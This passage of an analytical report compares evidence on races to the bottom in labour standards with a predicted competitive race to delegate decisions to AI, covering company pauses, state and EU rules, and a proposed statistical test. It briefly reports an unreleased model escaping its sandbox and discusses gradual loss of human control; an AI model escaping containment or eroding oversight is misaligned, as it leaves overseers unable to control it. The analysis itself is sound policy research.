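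Unions are less positive about the mechanism than one would expect from the official figures. In a September 2026 statement published by the Maquila Solidarity Network, unions and activists from all three countries complained of flawed investigations and long delays by the panels, and said that companies still pit workers against each other in a race to the bottom. The mechanism's future is also uncertain. The Rio Times' *US Auto Union Presses Mexico on Low Wages* (2026) reports that the United States declined in July 2026 to renew the USMCA, which now faces yearly reviews and remains in force until 2036.

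### Telling weak pressure from restrained pressure

For 1985 to 2002, weak competitive pressure probably explains the absence of a race to the bottom better than restraining rules do. The American labour condition on trade preferences was in force throughout, but penalties were rare, and the USMCA's factory-level complaints did not exist yet. Recorded labour standards fell despite the condition, though they might have fallen further without it.

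Neither Mosley and Uno's data nor WorkR can be used to compare the years before and after the rules began, because both start after Congress added the labour condition to the GSP programme in 1984. By 1985 the programme already had 117 beneficiaries.

Countries' reliance on the programme varied widely. China was never a beneficiary. At the start of the 2010s, the programme covered 86 per cent of Armenia's exports to the United States, but only about a quarter of Tunisia's and Zambia's. If the condition restrained competition, countries that relied less on the programme should have followed their competitors' cuts more closely. A researcher could test this by adding each country's reliance to Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's equation and letting ρ vary with it. Lyall's results are a reason to do the same with political alliance.

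This comparison is flawed because a labour clause can change standards in countries it doesn't cover. Guasti found that clauses in American trade agreements can lead to more abuses among the signatories' competitors. Uncovered countries would then look worse partly because of the clause, so the comparison would exaggerate how much the clause had restrained competition.

Some standards also fall outside the rules. The GSP condition covers unions, forced labour, child labour, minimum wages, hours and safety, but not protection against dismissal. Messerschmidt and Janz found that larger inflows of foreign investment went with weaker rules on dismissal, while collective rights improved. This pattern would appear if the rules restrained competition, since governments would compete on whatever the rules left out. But dismissal rules also cost employers more directly than union rights do, which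 may fully explain the pattern. Rules on working hours weakened too, even though the GSP condition covers them, which favours the cost explanation.

The most informative test would be what happens when a rule disappears. Foreign Policy In Focus, in an undated brief that argues for stronger enforcement, claims that governments ignored or reversed their worker-rights laws in virtually every case once American pressure eased. If this is true, it is strong evidence that rules had been holding back competitive pressure, but the claim comes from campaigners and needs checking country by country against similar countries that never faced American pressure.

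Mosley (2018), in *How the United States Can Devise Trade Agreements to Benefit People*, describes how Vietnam's government first resisted the labour terms of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement with the United States and other Pacific countries, then agreed to accept independent unions in return for access to export markets. The United States withdrew in January 2017. In a 2016 survey, Vietnamese firms were willing to pay more for labour improvements to enter the American market than to enter the Chinese one, but by 2017 many had turned their attention to China. This shows that firms' incentives changed, but it does not show that conditions in their factories got worse. Vietnam also stayed in the agreement that the remaining members signed in 2018, so it still had some reason to keep its promises.

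The whole GSP programme lapsed in 2020, as the Atlantic Council notes, and this allows a broader test. Every beneficiary lost its lower tariffs at once, so the United States could no longer threaten to withdraw them over labour rights. If that threat had been restraining governments, union rights should have deteriorated more after 2020 in countries that had relied heavily on the programme, and their competitors should then have weakened union rights too. CIRIGHTS runs to 2022 and the ILO's indicator to 2023, so there are enough data for a first attempt. The pandemic would complicate the test, because it disrupted exports and labour inspection in the same years. Governments may also have expected Congress to renew the programme and behaved as though the condition still applied.

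## What the evidence implies for a predicted race in AI delegation

Some AI researchers predict that competition will erode human control over decisions, as Chan and Ross feared it would erode labour standards. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become cheaper or better than people at most kinds of work, including management and government. Firms and governments will then face pressure to delegate work or decisions to these systems. "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," they write.

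A firm that keeps strict human oversight of its investments and choice of suppliers would decide more slowly than rivals that leave these decisions to AI systems, and might become unable to compete. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation would similarly fall behind. If only some countries limit delegation, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits mostly as stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

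They expect the loss of control to be hard to reverse because much of people's influence comes from being needed. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The right to form a union does little for workers whom software can replace. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argues that competition used to favour ordinary people. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. On this view, democracy spread through a race to the top, which could reverse once governments need their citizens less.

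*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people could tax AI's earnings at more than 50 per cent and share out the money, so wealth is more likely to concentrate among a few people than to pass to AI systems. This is a good answer for a single country. But a government that taxed AI heavily might lose AI companies to one that didn't, so the reply needs a reason why countries wouldn't undercut each other's taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that predictions of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

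### A race without copying

Unlike a race to the bottom, the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues predict doesn't require any government to change its rules. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One limits delegation and grows by 3 per cent a year, and the other has no limit and grows by 6 per cent. After 20 years, the country with the limit produces only 36 per cent of their combined output. A regression of one country's rules on the other's would show no effect, because neither has changed its rules.

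The labour studies mostly tested whether countries copied each other's standards. Olney came closest to testing for displacement, and found that stricter dismissal rules reduced American investment but fell far short of ending it.

Delegation could also spread without a race. If AI systems become cheaper and better, even firms with no serious rivals will use them more. Rising use of AI is therefore weak evidence of a race, just as a worldwide fall in labour scores was weak evidence that governments were following each other.

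### Which labour findings carry over

People have predicted a race to the bottom in labour standards since 1788, but the best test of competition among exporters found none. A plausible incentive is therefore not enough to show that a race will happen. However, that test covered only union rights and could have missed a modest race. The result is a reason to doubt that a race in AI delegation is inevitable, but it is little help in predicting whether one will happen.

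The disputed finding that competition affects labour practices more than labour laws seems more likely to carry over to AI delegation. Suppose a law requires a person to review every loan decision that an AI system makes. A bank could assign 1,000 decisions a day to one employee, who would have about 29 seconds for each. The law would be unchanged, but nobody would really be reviewing the loans. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to look for ways around limits, and to try harder the more money the limits cost them.

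*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests how such a race could begin. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If those teams do more work than people alone but express values that the people in them don't hold, human influence will shrink even though a person still approves every decision, and an index of AI laws would not record the change.

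Buyers are unlikely to prevent a race in AI delegation. Clothing brands had reason to fear campaigners and could send auditors to factories, but a bank's customer can't tell from a rejection letter whether a person made the decision. Software for detecting AI-written text makes too many mistakes to settle the question.

A California effect is more plausible for AI models than for delegation. A developer that sells one model everywhere may find it cheapest to build that model to the strictest market's rules, as carmakers did. Rules about who makes decisions inside a bank are more like rules about union rights in a factory, because the bank can follow them in one country but not in another.

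Employees may have more influence than customers, at least over AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and objects that Anthropic's strategy also leads its rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

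AI could also put pressure on labour standards directly. Kulveit and colleagues note that minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to human workers, while using AI systems carries few equivalent costs. A government that raised its standards might then lose jobs to software even if no factory moved abroad.

### How large the gains are

In game theory, an AI race resembles the example of the two governments competing for shirt factories, so it is likely only if each competitor gains by delegating regardless of what the others do. In the labour case, by one estimate, paying a living wage would add 2 to 12 per cent to the price importers pay for a garment.

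In an invented example, a firm spends 60 per cent of its costs on staff, which is close to labour's share of the American economy. It gives a quarter of their work to an AI system that costs a quarter as much as the staff did. The firm saves about 11 per cent of its total costs if nobody checks the AI's work, and less the more carefully people check it.

| Time people spend checking | Fall in the firm's total costs |
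|---|---|
| None | 11.25% |
| A tenth of the time the work used to take | 9.75% |
| Half of the time the work used to take | 3.75% |

In every row, the firm gains from using AI. The risk to human control depends on how much more it would gain by giving up the checks, which is 1.5 per cent of its costs if checking is quick and 7.5 per cent if it is slow. Those savings are similar to the cost of a living wage. If these figures are realistic, the temptation to drop oversight is about as strong as the temptation to undercut on labour standards, which researchers have struggled to show caused a race. The temptation to drop oversight would be stronger if AI did more of the work or if checking took almost as long as doing the work.

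Measured gains outside AI companies are smaller than the prediction might suggest. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff solve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. If staff are 60 per cent of costs, that would cut the total cost of each problem by about 8 per cent. But the staff still made the decisions, so the study doesn't show what a firm would gain by removing the staff.

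The gains inside AI companies are much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. No estimate of the cost of labour standards is close to the size of these gains, so a race is most likely to appear first among AI developers. They are unusual firms, however, because writing software is one of the things AI does best.

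These figures also give a rough idea of how much progress a developer loses by holding back. In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to improve future models. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If AI doubles the speed of research and the wait removes all of that help, a developer would lose 7 days of progress in a 14-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait. The real loss should be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model. A company could probably wait two weeks on its own, but waiting three months would be much riskier unless its rivals had to wait too.

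### Decades of data and months of change

Labour scores change slowly, and research on them takes years. Davies and Vadlamannati's test appeared nine years after their data ended. With the same delay, the first test of what governments did about AI in 2026 would appear in 2035.

By Amodei's account, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. A yearly panel would have about four rows per country for that period. It would also record two changes in the same year if one government relaxed its rules in February and its rival did so in June, so it couldn't show who followed whom.

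Governments usually move more slowly than this, so a race between them could be slower too. But they can change their practice quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, and Congress passed no law to impose or lift them.

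### Rules and pauses in late 2026

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Change | Main stated reason | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Later start | Technical standards not ready; simpler rules for business | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Dropped | Competition and lack of regulation | No replacement pledge to pause |
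| State laws in the US | Stricter | Fear of catastrophic harm | California's in force; New York's from January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Pauses by AI companies | Stricter in practice | An incident, or precaution | Anthropic's next training run due in January 2027 at the earliest |
| US position on global rules | Opposed | Race with China | No binding global rules |

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company citing competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches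 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The wool manufacturers of 1831 opposed shorter hours for much the same reason.

But Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and it promised to match its competitors' protections when they are more effective and cost about the same. It has thus said it will respond to rivals in both directions, much like a government with a positive ρ. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, adds that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones, so the pledge was weaker than it looked.

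Nine months later, Anthropic still delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This reverses the usual pattern in labour standards, since the written rule weakened while practice became stricter.

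*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's statement that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

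If competitors quickly displaced any company that slowed down, the leading companies would be unlikely to slow down voluntarily. But their delays have been short, and a company with a lead of several months can lose a few weeks and stay ahead. It is also hard to know how much the companies gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, and that its products kept appearing on schedule. Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

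Outside evaluators could help with this problem. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committed Anthropic to giving them the kind of access employees have, and in October the company agreed to an assessment by METR. OpenAI wants shared standards, partly because it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Sam Altman, its head, has discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes they may struggle to agree. Like Charles Hindley's treaty, shared standards would work only if each side could check the other.

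American states are tightening their AI rules, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits (Tam, 2026, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's law resembles California's, so the states may be copying each other's stricter rules, although the same fears could have led both to act. These laws mostly require companies to disclose information or carry out checks, and don't limit what a firm may delegate to AI. Governments seem to have treated labour rights similarly, strengthening those with little direct cost to investors.

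The European Union is harder to classify. It has postponed its duties on high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but the proposal was part of a package meant to make European business more competitive. The delay weakens the law while it lasts, whatever the reason. Counting it as part of a race would require evidence that the EU was responding to looser rules elsewhere.

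American opposition to global rules looks more like regulatory chill, and competition is the explicit reason. President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in November, after warning that it could hold the country back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He has also signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the industry, expects more rules after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a federal law would still need the president's signature.

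People who want AI development to slow down also disagree about how to respond to competition from China. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Both think that one country's limits could fail if another races ahead, but they disagree about how much time safety requires and whether to stop before there is a deal.

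### How to test for a race

A test of the predicted race would need separate scores for AI rules and for their enforcement. Researchers could score the rules from legal texts, counting a postponed duty as a fall in the score, and score enforcement from agencies' records of audits, fines and staff. This avoids the doubts about reporting that affect labour scores. Both scores should be quarterly and cover American states as well as countries.

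The equation would separate cuts by competitors from improvements:

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = \rho_D D_{i,t-1} + \rho_U U_{i,t-1} + \beta X_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here ΔL is the change in a government's score during a quarter. D is the sum of its competitors' falls in the previous quarter and U is the sum of their rises, with each competitor weighted by how closely it competes with that government. The other terms are the usual controls, country effects and an effect for each quarter. If a competitor with a weight of 0.6 loses three points and another with a weight of 0.2 gains two, D is −1.8 and U is 0.4. With ρ_D at 0.3 and ρ_U at 0.1, the government's own score would fall by 0.5 points.

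A positive ρ_D would be evidence of a race to the bottom, and a positive ρ_U would be indirect evidence of regulatory chill. Estimating the equation separately for rules and for enforcement would show whether enforcement weakens before the rules do.

The weights should stay fixed at their starting values and reflect actual competition. Governments that want AI companies to invest have different rivals from governments whose banks or factories use AI, so each kind of competition needs its own weights. If the weights differ between governments, the quarterly effects can remove anything that affects every country at once, such as the release of a much better model.

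Researchers would also need an instrument for competitors' rules. The American midterms would be a poor instrument for comparing states, because the same national swing affected many states at once.

Even a perfect version of this equation would not detect displacement. To find it, researchers would have to compare firms in the same industry that face different limits on delegation, to see whether those under strict limits lose market share. They could also measure how much of the growth in delegation comes from firms changing their methods and how much comes from faster growth among firms that already delegate.

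The first results would probably be imprecise, because governments have so far postponed or weakened only a handful of AI rules, whereas Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi had more than 750 cases in which competitors' standards had fallen. But a finding of no race would be easier to interpret for AI than for labour, where binding international rules may have restrained governments, because such rules barely exist for AI. Enforcement data are the scarcest. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so researchers have only a short time to record what developers do before the rules apply to them.
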